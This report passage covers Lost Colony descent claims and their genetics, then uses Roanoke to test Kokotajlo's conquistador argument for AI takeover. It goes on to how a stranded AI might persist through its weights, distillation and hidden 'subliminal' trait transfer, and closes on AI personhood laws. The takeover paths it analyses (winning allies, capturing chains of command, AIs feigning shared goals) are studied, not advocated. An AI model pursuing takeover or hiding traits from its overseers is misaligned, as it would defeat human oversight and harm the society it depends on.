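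Two earlier reports do not help much. Francis Yeardley wrote in 1654 that a chief hunting on or near Roanoke Island had shown English visitors the ruins of Raleigh's fort. The part of his letter that McMillan quotes does not mention what became of the people who lived there. James Sprunt, a North Carolina historian whom Estes also quotes, claimed that Coree Indians told settlers in 1669 that the Hatteras had adopted the colonists, including Virginia Dare. That would predate Lawson's account, but Sprunt was writing in the 1890s, when Virginia Dare was famous.

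No document records that the Croatoan became the Hatteras Indians. The main reason to think they did is that both groups lived on the same island. Estes and her colleagues matched three villages, shown on a map based on White's drawings, to places at or near Buxton, Brigand's Bay and Hatteras village, and deeds from the early eighteenth century mention Indian towns in the same area. But the peoples of this coast moved and regrouped during the seventeenth century, so the Hatteras of Lawson's time may have included families from elsewhere.

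Lawson counted only sixteen Hatteras fighting men, which suggests a population of about 64 to 80. The Hatteras sided with the English in the Tuscarora War of 1711–12, and the war left them so poor that they asked the colonial government for corn. In 1759 the government granted land on the island to an Indian named Thomas Elks. A neighbour, Job Carr, objected that Elks was a Mattamuskeet from the mainland who had married in, and that "the true line of the Hatteras Indians are mostly dead". Estes concludes that the tribe no longer existed by then, but adds that its descendants may not have died out. Some people who believe they are descended from the Hatteras have tried to re-establish the tribe.

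### McMillan's surnames

The best-known claim of descent concerns a different people, who live in Robeson County, about 200 miles from Hatteras. In 1885 Hamilton McMillan, who represented the county in the state legislature, introduced a law that recognised them as Croatan Indians and gave them their own schools. Native Heritage Project's *Hamilton McMillan Revisited* (2013) reports that he had become convinced they were descended from Raleigh's colonists and used this claim to win support for the schools. In 1887 the legislature created the Croatan Normal School, now the University of North Carolina at Pembroke.

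North Carolina's schools were segregated, and officials had been classifying the Robeson County Indians as Black. NCGenWeb's *An American Mystery*, an account from the time, describes McMillan telling the legislature that this was a great injustice and that the Indians deserved separate schools. English ancestors and a historic tribal name both helped his case. He may well have believed what he said, but the legislature was deciding on schools and legal status, so its use of the name Croatan is not independent evidence of ancestry.

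According to NCpedia's *Lumbee Indians*, the theory is that the colonists married into the Croatoan and that their descendants had reached the Robeson County area by 1650. McMillan's main evidence was a list of surnames. According to East Carolina University's summary of his pamphlet, he compared family names in the community with White's list of colonists and marked the matches. He also relied on reports of Indians with grey or blue eyes and auburn hair.

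Many of the colonists' surnames are too common to be evidence of descent. White's list includes Brown, Cooper, Harris, Johnson, Jones, Smith, Taylor and Wright, and almost any large English-speaking community in the South would have had several of them. McMillan needed to show that the Robeson County Indians had more of the colonists' names than their white and Black neighbours did. A rare name from the list, such as Cotsmur or Shaberdge, would be much better evidence than Smith.

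The Hatteras people did not use surnames when the English met them again, and they probably traced descent through women. Estes thinks it unlikely, though not impossible, that families in such a society kept English surnames for five generations or more and then passed them on intact.

Another problem, according to Kupperman (1986), is the gap of more than 150 years between the end of the Roanoke settlement and the emergence of the tribe in Robeson County. She also notes that historians increasingly respect oral tradition, which McMillan cited in support of his argument. But Estes found no record from before McMillan's work in the 1880s that links this community to the colonists.

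McMillan filled the gap in the evidence with guesses. He wrote that the Croatoan had invited the colonists to live with them and that the colonists told White they would accept, but White recorded neither. He also quoted a missionary's 1703 letter about a "very civilized" Indian nation of 100,000 people. He admitted that the number was exaggerated and the location vague, but still identified these people as partly Croatoan because he could think of no other tribe that fitted.

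### Lumbee history without the colonists

Officials and neighbours called the Robeson County community Croatan, Cherokee and other names before it became known as the Lumbee in the 1950s, after the Lumber River. Congress adopted the name in the Lumbee Act of 1956 but denied the tribe the services that other recognised tribes received. The act's preamble repeated the surname argument, listing Oxendine, Locklear and Lowery among the family names supposedly found on the roster of the earliest English settlements, but none of the three is on White's list.

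Lowery (2018), in *The Lumbee Indians*, calls the Lost Colony one of many origin stories and writes that her ancestors "appropriated that story and made it their own". Her genealogy of her own family, written in verse, begins with the People before they had English names. In it, men such as James Lowry and John Oxendine from Virginia and Robert Locklear from Granville District bring the names later. Of the first five surnames she gives, only Brooks resembles a colonist's, John Brooke. This is one family's history, but it suggests that men from elsewhere brought the surnames in the eighteenth century, which is a simpler explanation than McMillan's.

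Lowery treats kinship and place as the basis of Lumbee life. On that view, the Lumbee would be the same people even if every colonist had died in 1587, and proven descent from Ananias Dare would not make anyone more Lumbee. She can therefore think that the Croatoan probably took in the settlers without making her own people's history depend on it.

The old theory still affects politics. Barnes (2025), speaking from the experience of the Shawnee, opposed Lumbee recognition before a Senate committee. He listed the Lost Colony and Croatan among several identities that he said the group had claimed without documents. Historians can fairly examine the group's name changes, but white legislators and officials had a large part in choosing the names. Lowery argues that slavery, segregation and the elimination of Indian people produced the categories that the Lumbee have had to fit.

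Congress granted the Lumbee full federal recognition the following month. According to the Lumbee Tribe (2025), it became the 575th recognised tribe on 18 December 2025, when President Trump signed a defence bill that included the Lumbee Fairness Act. *North Carolina's Lumbee Tribe receives full federal recognition after 137-year effort* (Wright, 2025) dates the start of the campaign to 1888. The government added the tribe to its official list on 30 January 2026, according to the Department of the Interior's *Lumbee Tribe Added to Official List of Federally Recognized Tribes* (2026).

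### One ancestor and thirty newcomers

A family tree has two places for parents, four for grandparents and 2<sup>15</sup>, or 32,768, for ancestors fifteen generations back. At 29 years a generation, that reaches the time of the colony. A colonist in one of those places contributes on average 1/32,768 of a living person's genome, or about 0.003 per cent.

Most descendants would not inherit even that much, because DNA is passed on in blocks. A parent passes on 22 ordinary chromosomes, and about 33 new breaks divide them further in each generation. Fifteen generations back, each parent's side of the family tree has 16,384 places, but the DNA from that side is divided into only roughly 22 + (33 × 14) = 484 blocks. So only about 3 per cent of a colonist's descendants through a single line would carry any of that colonist's ordinary DNA. A test of those chromosomes could not detect the other 97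 per cent's descent from the colonist.

A whole community, by contrast, can keep the same share of newcomer ancestry indefinitely. If 30 newcomers join 200 hosts, they supply 30/230, or 13 per cent, of the group's ancestry. Apart from chance, that share stays the same as long as everyone marries and has children at the same rate regardless of origin.

The two figures agree because the same few people appear many times in each family tree. After fifteen generations, the thirty newcomers would fill about 4,270 of the 32,768 places, or about 142 each. Each place accounts for about 0.003 per cent of a person's ancestry, so each newcomer would contribute about 0.43 per cent, and all thirty together 13 per cent.

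The colonists would stop being a separate group long before that. By about 1700, four generations on, each person would have sixteen ancestors among the original 230 people. The chance that all sixteen were hosts is (200/230)<sup>16</sup>, or about 11 per cent. Nearly nine people in ten would have at least one colonist ancestor, while almost nobody would have only English ancestors. The colonists' language and leaders could have disappeared decades earlier without reducing their 13 per cent share of the population's ancestry.

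The colonists' actual share of ancestry could have been lower if many of the single Englishmen never found wives, or higher if an epidemic killed far more Croatoans than colonists. Over a long period, marriage with outsiders matters most. If a tenth of the parents in each generation came from outside, the colonists' share would fall from 13 per cent to less than 3 per cent after fifteen generations.

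The model also raises a problem with Lawson's report of grey eyes. A person usually needs a light-eye variant from both parents to have grey or blue eyes. If four-fifths of the colonists' copies of the gene were the light-eye variant and none of their hosts' were, about one person in ninety would have light eyes in a group with 13 per cent English ancestry. The Hatteras population in Lawson's time was probably smaller than ninety. For one person in ten to have light eyes, English ancestry would have to be about 40 per cent, equivalent to 130 newcomers joining 200 hosts. Chance can change these figures considerably in a small community, and Lawson did not say how many people he meant by "frequently". But if he was right, either a large part of the colony joined a small host population or later Europeans also contributed.

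### The search for a matching line

Two kinds of DNA avoid this dilution. A father passes his Y chromosome to his sons almost unchanged. A mother passes her mitochondrial DNA, a small separate set of genes, to all her children, but only her daughters pass it on. A Y-chromosome match can therefore connect men whose common ancestor lived centuries ago, even if they have different surnames.

Y-chromosome and mitochondrial DNA tests each follow only one of the 32,768 lines of descent that lead back fifteen generations. A colonist who had only daughters would have left no Y-chromosome line, however many descendants he had. If a population stays the same size and the number of sons varies at random, only about one male line in nine lasts fifteen generations, so thirty men would leave three or four lines. The Hatteras population shrank, so fewer probably survived there. Mitochondrial DNA is even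 less promising, because the colony had few women and most were probably married to other colonists.

Estes started a Y-chromosome project in 2007. She planned to find families in England related to the colonists and test two men in each, descended from different sons, to confirm that the line was unbroken. She would then compare the results with those of men from early families in eastern North Carolina. John Dare, the son Ananias left behind, was the obvious candidate because his male-line descendants would carry Ananias's Y chromosome. But John disappears from the records soon after he received a guardian in 1594, and Estes could not trace any other colonist's family to living men.

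Without such a reference sample, a European Y chromosome in a family with Hatteras ancestors shows only that a European man fathered a son somewhere in the line. He could have been a colonist before about 1630, a trader or whaler after 1650, or one of the English settlers who took up land on the island after 1711. Even a match with a colonist's family in England would not prove descent from the colonist, because a descendant of his brother or cousin could have emigrated later.

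The project's most interesting results are two possible links to surnames on White's list of colonists. Jonas Squires was born in about 1705 in Hyde County, on the mainland opposite Hatteras. One of his descendants differed from a man named Topham at 4 of 37 tested markers, and White's list includes a Thomas Topan. But Squires owned a mill and called himself a planter, so Estes thinks he probably did not come from the impoverished Native community. A man from the Gaskill family, which lived on Ocracoke by 1787, differed by three mutations from a man named Bright, whose surname is also on the list. Estes wrote that this "could be nothing or could be significant". Neither Topham nor Bright has been proven to come from a colonist's family.

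FamilyTreeDNA's *LostColonyYDNA* project now has 276 members but is listed as inactive because nobody has identified and tested the colonists' families in England. Testing more volunteers from North Carolina cannot make up for the missing English samples.

### What newer methods could do

Since Estes described her project in 2018, researchers have found a way to use the rest of the genome. In *The genetic legacy of the 17th-century colonial capital of St. Mary's City*, Harney, Jewett and colleagues (2026) studied 49 people buried at an English settlement founded in Maryland in 1634. They compared the 25 best-preserved European genomes with those of 11.5 million participants in 23andMe's research, looking for long stretches of shared DNA inherited from a common ancestor. More than 1.3 million participants matched at least one of the 25.

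Most of these people were collateral relatives, descended from a sibling, cousin or more distant relation of someone in the cemetery rather than from the person buried there. Smithsonian Magazine's *Groundbreaking DNA Analysis Identifies 1.3 Million Living Relatives* reports Harney's estimate that about 9,000 were very likely direct descendants or very close relatives of the colonists.

The team also proposed names for three of the dead. Two participants shared unusually large amounts of DNA with one of the three, a man, so the team searched their family trees for common ancestors. It then ruled out candidates whose age, birthplace or date of death did not fit the skeleton. The best remaining candidate was Leonard Greene. If the identification is right, two related skeletons would be those of his parents, Anne Cox and Thomas Greene, Maryland's second governor.

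The same method could search for descendants of a Roanoke colonist without relying on surnames or an unbroken male line. It would need a genome from the colonist or a close relative, perhaps from a burial. Estes's group found human remains near Buxton, but the bones were badly decayed, and after the Lumbee expressed concern, the group did not test them.

Even with a colonist's genome, a match with an ordinary white family in North Carolina would mean little, since the shared DNA could have come through a relative of the colonist who emigrated later. Researchers would need to find matches concentrated among people with Native ancestors from the coast. Family trees would help less than they did in Maryland, because written records on Hatteras begin only in the 1690s. The shared blocks of DNA would also be close to the limit of detection. A block that survived for fifteen generations would average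 about 7 centimorgans, the unit geneticists use for distance along a chromosome. Harney and colleagues ignored blocks shorter than 6 centimorgans in their better samples and 9 in their poorer ones.

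## Roanoke and the argument from conquest to AI takeover

Whether or not the colonists have living descendants, their settlement failed, even though they had guns and their neighbours did not. This matters for an argument about artificial intelligence based on colonial expeditions that succeeded. Daniel Kokotajlo worked out the argument in detail in 2020, while writing for AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI. He thought the basic idea had probably come from someone else's online comment.

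### Kokotajlo's argument

*Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (Kokotajlo, 2020) describes three conquests from the early sixteenth century. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in April 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannon, to conquer an empire of several million people. He took the Aztec emperor hostage in the capital, Tenochtitlan, but an uprising drove him out with heavy losses. He regrouped at Tlaxcala, a city hostile to the Aztecs. For the final assault in May 1521 he had about 1,000 Spanish troops, between 80,000 and 200,000 Native allies, 16 cannon and 13 boats. This force defeated between 80,000 and 300,000 Aztec warriors, who had 400 boats.

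Francisco Pizarro entered Inca territory in 1532 with 168 soldiers, captured the emperor at a meeting and then ruled through puppets. Afonso de Albuquerque, a Portuguese commander, usually had about a thousand soldiers. By 1513 he had seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean, sometimes from enemies with more cannon.

Kokotajlo thinks better technology was only part of the explanation. He doubts that 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them his equipment, trained them and left. He suggests that the Europeans were also more cunning in strategy and diplomacy, because they had done this sort of thing before. Pizarro could copy Cortés, and the Portuguese had been taking African ports for a century.

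Kokotajlo concluded that an AI might not need an overwhelming lead to take power. Better software for drones, cyberwarfare and propaganda might be enough, and the AI could work through human allies. It might begin by advising one side in a human conflict and end up as the real ruler. He stated the historical claim cautiously, writing that such conquests are "occasionally possible", that he was not a historian and that his cases proved nothing about AI.

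Allies are central to Kokotajlo's argument. In his June 2020 talk *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he called military takeover "a diplomatic process in which you convince people to obey you". A conqueror can start small and use the allies won in one battle to fight the next. By his figures, only about one in 80 to one in 200 of the attackers at Tenochtitlan was Spanish, and the attackers may have outnumbered the defenders. The assault is therefore good evidence that a small group can come to lead a large coalition, but it does not show that a small army can beat a large one.

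### Disease and disorder

Several readers, including Matthew Barnett, objected that Kokotajlo had understated the effects of disease. Smallpox spread through Mexico during the war. In Peru an epidemic had killed an earlier emperor, and his sons were fighting over the succession when Pizarro arrived. Kokotajlo at first added a caveat that his conclusion might hold only in times of "chaos & disruption", but he withdrew the caveat after reading three long history books.

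One of his replies is that Cortés, by his estimate, landed with about a thousandth as many troops as Tenochtitlan had, so even if disease had killed nine-tenths of the defenders, they would still have outnumbered the Spaniards by a hundred to one. But this assumes that the survivors could fight and organise as well as before, which is unlikely if an epidemic has killed commanders and left crops unharvested. A better argument for his side is that Cortés had held the emperor hostage before smallpox reached the capital. Disease therefore cannot explain how Cortés got that far, though it may help explain why the city fell.

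Kokotajlo also points out that neither plague nor civil war helped Afonso. However, Afonso was trying to hold ports, not overthrow whole empires. Kokotajlo adds that Afonso had more reinforcements and support from home than the other two, so the only case that excludes disease is also the one in which the home society helped most.

Kokotajlo replies that civil wars and rebellions are common, so an invader who needs disorder may not have to wait long. That is reasonable, but a divided region does not always fall to newcomers. The Carolina Algonquians were fighting one another when the English arrived, and Harriot reported many deaths from disease, but the English gained no lasting control of the coast in the 1580s.

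### Later uses of the comparison

Later writers have often cited the same conquests without Kokotajlo's caution. *Precedents for the Unprecedented*, an essay written with extensive help from AI, uses Cortés, Pizarro and the Portuguese as precedents for a takeover by superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people. It attributes Cortés's victory to a "tiny coalition", which is hard to reconcile with his 80,000 or more allies. Its account of Pizarro is more useful. By capturing the emperor, Pizarro gained control of the Inca state's chain of command and could use it for his own purposes.

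In Kokotajlo's more recent work, the AIs do not start as a small outside force. In April 2025 he and the writer Scott Alexander discussed their scenario *AI 2027* with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. In the version that ends badly, the AIs only pretend to share their makers' goals. During an arms race between the United States and China, the society they later overthrow supplies and arms them and puts them to work throughout much of the economy.

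A military coup is a closer precedent for that scenario than a landing on a foreign coast. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) uses the Chilean coup of 11 September 1973 as its example of a sudden takeover. The armed forces overthrew President Salvador Allende and ended 46 years of democratic rule. The state they attacked already supplied their bases, weapons and pay, so they didn't need ships from overseas. Roanoke has little bearing on an AI in that position. It is more relevant to an AI that starts outside the institutions it tries to control, or that loses its supporters before it has replaced them.

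### What the conquerors received from home

Kokotajlo wrote that the conquests were "more or less completed without support from home". He meant that nothing like the whole of Spain or Portugal was fighting, which is true. But he also described Cortés's men as cut off from resupply, which seems inconsistent with his own figures. Cortés landed with about 500 men, lost many of them and had about 1,000 Spaniards for the final assault, so at least half of that force must have arrived after he did.

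Most of Cortés's reinforcements came from an army sent to arrest him. He was acting illegally, and the governor of Cuba sent Pánfilo de Narváez after him with a force about twice the size of his own. Cortés defeated it and enlisted the survivors. Historians usually trace the smallpox epidemic to the same fleet, so disease and reinforcements, two of the competing explanations for his victory, arrived together. More ships brought men, horses and gunpowder over the following year. Cuba, a Spanish colony, was a short voyage away, whereas White needed ten weeks to get home from Roanoke.

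Pizarro also received reinforcements, which White's colonists never did. His partner Diego de Almagro joined him in April 1533 with about 150 men, nearly doubling his force before it marched on the Inca capital, Cuzco. When the puppet emperor Manco Inca rebelled in 1536, the Spanish sent reinforcements from Lima, which they had founded near a harbour the year before. Manco's army destroyed four columns of these troops but failed to retake Cuzco, and the Spanish still won.

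Pizarro had a royal licence from 1529, and the king made Cortés governor of the conquered territory in 1522. Kokotajlo allows that the two men's claim to represent a powerful state may have been crucial in getting them audiences with the emperors. The Roanoke colonists also had legal backing, through Raleigh's charter, and could have told the Croatoan that more English were coming. But that promise would have grown less convincing with each summer that no ship appeared.

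This makes Kokotajlo's example of the 500 local warriors less useful than it looks. Local warriors with Cortés's equipment would have lacked his experience, but also a nearby Spanish colony and a king to recognise their conquests. If they failed, it would be hard to tell whether the cause was a lack of cunning or a lack of support.

A home society can also send another expedition if one fails. *Some random thoughts about historical colonization conflicts*, an essay written partly with AI in mind, finds no clearly good strategy for the Aztecs. Killing Cortés and his men might only have gained them time before another force came. If each expedition independently has a one in five chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one of five succeeds is 1 − 0.8<sup>5</sup>, or about 67 per cent. In practice both sides learn from earlier attempts, so the true figure could be higher or lower.

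On that longer view, Roanoke was a failed expedition within a successful colonisation. The English returned to the region in 1607 and eventually took the whole coast. Similarly, stopping one dangerous AI would not necessarily prevent its developer, or a competitor, from building another. An AI might also reinforce itself by running more copies, which no expedition could do, but only if it had the computers for them.

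### Roanoke and the conquests compared

Kokotajlo did not discuss Roanoke. The comparison below is an inference from the two sets of events, not an argument from the AI literature.

| | Cortés | Pizarro | Afonso | Roanoke, 1587 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial numbers | About 500 men | 168 soldiers | Usually about 1,000 soldiers | About 115 men, women and children |
| Weapons | Steel, horses, some cannon | Steel, horses, some guns | Better ships, armour and cannon | Guns, pikes and small cannon |
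| Aim | Conquer an empire | Conquer an empire | Seize ports | Settle |
| Local allies | Tens of thousands of warriors | Some Inca generals and a puppet emperor | Factions in local conflicts | The Croatoan |
| Disease among local people | Epidemic during the war | Epidemic before and during the conquest | Not a factor | Many deaths in 1585–86, unknown after 1587 |
| Resupply | Spanish force at least doubled | Repeated reinforcements | Support from Portugal | None |

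The Roanoke colonists were far less outnumbered than Cortés, so unusually bad numbers do not explain their failure. The strongest chief Harriot described could raise seven or eight hundred fighting men, and the colony had about 87 men, so the odds against such a chief were roughly nine to one. Cortés faced odds of about a thousand to one when he landed. Roanoke therefore counts against the claim that a small, better-armed group usually wins, though a single failure cannot refute it. It does not contradict Kokotajlo, who said only that such a group sometimes wins.

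Four cases cannot show whether resupply made the difference. The three commanders who received it succeeded and the colony that did not receive it failed, but the commanders also set out to take territory by force, while White's colonists were families looking for somewhere to live. Timing is another problem for the resupply explanation, because if Spanish raiders really did find the settlement deserted in June 1588, the colonists had left it within ten months, before they could have known that relief would take years.

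Lane's garrison of 1585–86 is a fairer comparison in its aims. Lane was a soldier who seized Menatonon and killed Wingina, methods much like those of Cortés and Pizarro. Neither act gave him control of the country or solved his food problem, and he went home less than three weeks after the killing. This may be partly because the region had no empire to capture. Pizarro could give orders through a captive emperor, but Wingina's death gave Lane no authority over the Chowanoke or the Weapemeoc. A captured ruler is much more useful in a centralised society, and the same may be true of any institution an AI managed to control.

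Jamestown is the best comparison for the effect of resupply. It began in the same region twenty years later, with about as many people as White's colony and similar weapons, and it also suffered drought, hunger and heavy losses. In June 1610 the survivors gave up and sailed down the river for home, but turned back when they learned that a new governor had arrived with men and provisions. Without the governor's fleet, Jamestown would probably have been another abandoned English settlement. The comparison is imperfect because the first Jamestown settlers were all men and boys, and the company backing them had more money than Raleigh.

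### What a fair sample would contain

Kokotajlo anticipated the charge that he had picked only successes. He answered in the original post that three such conquerors from one small part of Europe, within a few decades, could hardly be a coincidence. Before looking for a third case, he had also predicted that there would be one, and he found Afonso after about twenty minutes of searching. This is decent evidence that Cortés and Pizarro were not unique. But he was looking for another successful conqueror, so he could not learn from the search how many had failed.

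When someone asked about failures after his talk, Kokotajlo guessed that six to twelve parties had wandered around the Americas, found little and died of starvation or something similar, and he added that this nearly happened to Cortés and Pizarro. With two successes in the Americas, his guess implies a success rate of about 14 to 25 per cent. He could fairly object that most of the failed parties never found an empire to attack. The rate would be higher among expeditions that reached a capital, but reaching one was already a considerable success.

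Choosing cases by their results, called selection on the outcome, makes an estimate of how often something happens almost worthless, though one real example is still enough to show that it can happen. *Precedents for the Unprecedented* deliberately collects cases in which a pattern "has already caused serious harm", so even a long list of them could not show how likely an AI takeover is.

A fair sample would select expeditions by how they began. It might include every European party of fewer than 1,000 people that landed between 1492 and 1610, intending to stay or conquer, in a region where Europeans held no territory. That sample would include Cortés and Pizarro, but also the 39 men Columbus left on Hispaniola in 1493, who were all dead when he returned later that year. It would also include Narváez, who landed in Florida in 1528 with several hundred men. Only four of those who marched inland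 are known to have reached Mexico. Lane's garrison, Grenville's fifteen men, White's colonists and Jamestown would each count as a separate expedition.

Researchers would then record each party's numbers, weapons, aims, allies and supplies, and its position after a fixed period such as ten years. They would need to distinguish parties that died out from those that withdrew or were absorbed, since people can survive a failed expedition. Some failures would be missing from the data altogether. Roanoke is well known because White came back and Hakluyt printed his account, but a party that disappeared and had no governor return to report it might have left hardly any record.

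Even with a complete list, it would be hard to measure the effect of support from home, because support often followed success. Reports of gold attracted men and ships to Mexico and Peru, while Raleigh's investors were losing interest in a colony that had produced no profit. The most informative cases would be ones where supplies failed for reasons unrelated to the expedition's prospects. The loss of Grenville's fleet in 1588 comes close, since the government took his ships to fight Spain.

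## What merging into a host society would mean for a stranded AI

The Roanoke colonists may have survived even though their expedition failed. An AI system could end up in a similar position if its developer closed down or abandoned it. A stranded AI keeps running without its developer's support and must get computing power, electricity and repairs from others. None of the AI sources below mentions Roanoke, so the comparisons with the colonists are this report's own inferences.

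### What could survive

If the Croatoan absorbed the colonists, the aim of building an English city under Raleigh's charter was probably the first thing to be lost. A skill such as smithing would have lasted only while someone taught it and there was iron to work. The colonists would all have died by the late seventeenth century, but their share of the population's ancestry could have lasted indefinitely.

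An individual colonist corresponds to one running copy of an AI model, which ends when someone switches off the machine. The model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how it behaves, can outlast every running copy. They have no effect until someone runs them, but anyone with the file and suitable hardware can start a new copy. In this way they resemble a line of descendants, except that each new copy gets all of the weights, while a child inherits only half of a parent's DNA.

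A stranded AI's hosts could keep many of its abilities without keeping the AI by distilling it, which means training another model on its output. Its goals are more likely to survive in its own weights, though the hosts could change those goals by retraining it. In a reply to a comment on *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy*, Matthew Barnett imagines an AI that served a billionaire who has died. The AI might keep pursuing what it thinks the billionaire would have wanted. The colony's assistants similarly held authority from a patron they could no longer reach.

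### Traits passed through training data

Distillation can also pass on traits that nobody meant to teach, an effect that Alex Cloud and colleagues named subliminal learning. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026) describes the experimental design and repeats part of it. The experimenters tell a "teacher" model that it loves a certain animal, then ask it to continue lists of random numbers. They filter out anything that refers to the animal and train a "student", which starts as a copy of the same original model, on 10,000 of the remaining lists. A control student trains on lists from a model that had no such instruction. When asked for its favourite animal, the first student often names the teacher's favourite more frequently than the control does.

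The size of the effect varies a great deal. The most striking case that van der Weijden and colleagues report involved politicians instead of animals. The student of a Trump-favouring teacher named Donald Trump in about 78 per cent of its answers, compared with about 0.06 per cent for the control student. Both were versions of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. But students of teachers that favoured elephants, dogs or tigers became less likely to name those animals, and a European model, Ministral, showed almost no effect. The signal is also hard to detect. A simple statistical classifier could barely tell a trait-bearing teacher's numbers from ordinary ones, scoring 0.53 where guessing would score 0.5.

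Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, tested how long a trait lasts when each student model becomes the next teacher. They trained three copies of the same Qwen model to prefer owls and ran each line for ten generations, starting every student from a fresh copy of the original model. The first teachers named owls in every answer. Their students did so in 55.6 per cent of answers, and the tenth generation did so in 21.1 per cent. The original model never named an owl in 300 answers.

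After the first step, the rate fell by an average of about 10 per cent per generation. A colonist's expected share of a descendant's DNA halves each generation, to less than 0.1 per cent after ten. The two figures measure different things, but they illustrate how intermarriage dilutes a line of descent. Each owl student learned from one predecessor, with nothing from outside to dilute the trait. Vo and colleagues point out that nobody has tested whether such traits survive when a model learns from several others at once. They also chose two of their three lines because the teachers produced plenty of usable numbers, so a typical trait might fade faster.

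A trait can also persist without showing in a model's answers. When the team removed the standard opening instruction that Qwen models receive, the tenth-generation students stopped naming owls, but their internal activity still had between 26 and 29 per cent of the shift seen in their teachers. When the team added a student's shift to the untreated model, still without the instruction, that model began naming owls. At the strongest setting, it named owls in 7 to 35 per cent of its answers, depending on the student, and in 19 per cent on average.

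Other results suggest that this is an unreliable way for a trait to survive. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that the effect disappeared when they adjusted all of a student's weights instead of using LoRA, a method that trains a small add-on and needs less computing power. The effect also depended on the opening instruction. One student named wolves in 50.4 per cent of answers when the instruction matched the one used in training, but in only 12.9 per cent without it, compared with 8.9 per cent for the untreated model.

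Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, tested a narrower channel, in which a "judge" model with a favourite animal influenced the student only by scoring its output. They found transfer in 17 of 48 settings, but the shifts were small, and they detected none when the judge came from a different model family. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that a student can pick up a related preference, such as a different colour, more strongly than the teacher's own.

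Hidden traits transfer most consistently between models built from the same original, according to *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026), though they can pass between different models if the training questions cover a broad range of subjects. A stranded AI would therefore be most likely to leave hidden traits in closely related models, whereas most of the colonists' descendants would have come from marriages outside the group. These experiments are weak evidence that an AI's aims could survive in other models, because a liking for owls is very different from a goal that takes planning to pursue.

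A personality can spread more openly. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "Sydney", a volatile and sometimes hostile character that appeared in Microsoft's Bing Chat in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it online, journalists wrote about it, and the text entered the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting could then bring out similar behaviour in models from other companies. Sydney survived as a story that other systems could act out, much as the Hatteras people still spoke of ancestors who could read after the colonists were gone.

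### Dependence, trade and law

Some writers expect an AI with its own aims to join its hosts' economy if they let it, because it needs them. In *Self-sufficient AI*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) describes a self-sufficient AI population as one that could go on copying itself indefinitely if every human died. Her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, explains that robots would have to maintain the power supply and the buildings, and eventually mine quartz, make silicon wafers and etch new chips. In January 2026 she thought AI self-sufficiency might happen within five years and was more likely than not within ten.

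The journalist Timothy B. Lee thinks it will take much longer. In a conversation published as *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, he put the chance of self-sufficiency within twenty years at less than 10 per cent and gave a median estimate of fifty years. He argued that robots break down too often and that much of what chip workers know is not in any textbook. If those workers all vanished, he said, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Cotra replied that companies would already have trained AIs on this work because it was profitable, or that the AIs could learn it by trial and error. But she guessed that sustaining today's AIs takes tens of millions of people, and Lee agreed.

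A stranded AI would find it harder than the colonists to become self-sufficient. Lane's men could not make fish traps, but the Croatoan could have taught White's colonists in a season, and the colonists would have needed less help after one good harvest. An AI cannot replace a chip factory by learning a craft. To keep running, it would need an entire industrial economy, which gives it a strong reason to avoid wrecking that economy.

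In *Consider granting AIs freedom* (2024), Matthew Barnett argues that people should make it in an AI's interest to obey the law. He considers an AI of roughly human ability that wants only to have as many paperclips as possible. If it steals, people may shut it down, and it gets no more paperclips. If the law lets it own property and make contracts, it can get more by working and buying them. The idea comes from Salib and Goldstein's *AI Rights for Human Safety*. A commentary published by LawAI notes that companies and states already hold such rights, which let parties with conflicting goals avoid damaging fights. Humans would have their own reason to agree. *Give AIs a stake in the future* argues that once AIs outcompete people economically, people's savings will keep their value only if property law survives, so the AIs need to benefit from it too.

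One reader of *Consider granting AIs freedom* objected that an AI that gains from owning property might gain even more by also secretly breaking other rules. The reader argued that people mostly obey rules because they badly want to fit in, and an AI may not want to. Barnett answered that wars and crimes come from bad incentives and failed bargains, not from different values alone. But he accepted that his scheme would not restrain an AI that valued theft for its own sake.

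Roanoke partly supports the objection. Lane's garrison depended on Wingina for food and both sides had gained from trade, but the English killed him anyway when supplies ran short. Dependence can make a group desperate as well as cooperative. But Lane was expecting ships from England, and a group with no hope of relief would have had more to lose by killing its hosts.

The number of people an AI depends on matters too. If it needs tens of millions, it needs a functioning society with roads, courts and wages. Cotra worries about an AI that needs only a few thousand, because it might be able to rely on coerced people or willing helpers. An AI in that position would have much less reason to obey the law.

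### Hosts who decide on legal standing

For the colonists, a place in a Croatoan town would have depended on the chief and on families willing to adopt or marry them. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) takes a similar view of legal standing, treating personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that a community confers for practical reasons, whatever the AI is like inside. Its main example, which is close to a stranded AI, is a system that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running for years after its owner dies. If the system harms someone, there is nobody to sue. The paper suggests borrowing from maritime law, which lets a court seize a ship when its owner is out of reach. A court could seize the AI's money or halt its software in the same way.

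Personhood of this kind would be partly a burden to the AI, but it would also be useful, because a court must recognise something before anyone can sue it. Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, expects AI agents to use contracts and courts as well as be subject to them.

Several American states are moving the other way. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio* counts bills in twelve states since 2022 that would deny AI systems personhood, declare them non-conscious or make related rules. Four had passed, in Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee, the last signed in April 2026, according to AI Law Wiki. A Kentucky legislator announced another bill in September (James 2026, *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*). The Ohio bill would also ban marrying an AI system or appointing one to manage a company, according to LexisNexis' *AI Industry Looking to Spend Big on State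 Races Next Year* (2025). The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) criticises the laws for having no expiry date and requiring no scientific review, and notes that a legal challenge to Utah's is pending.

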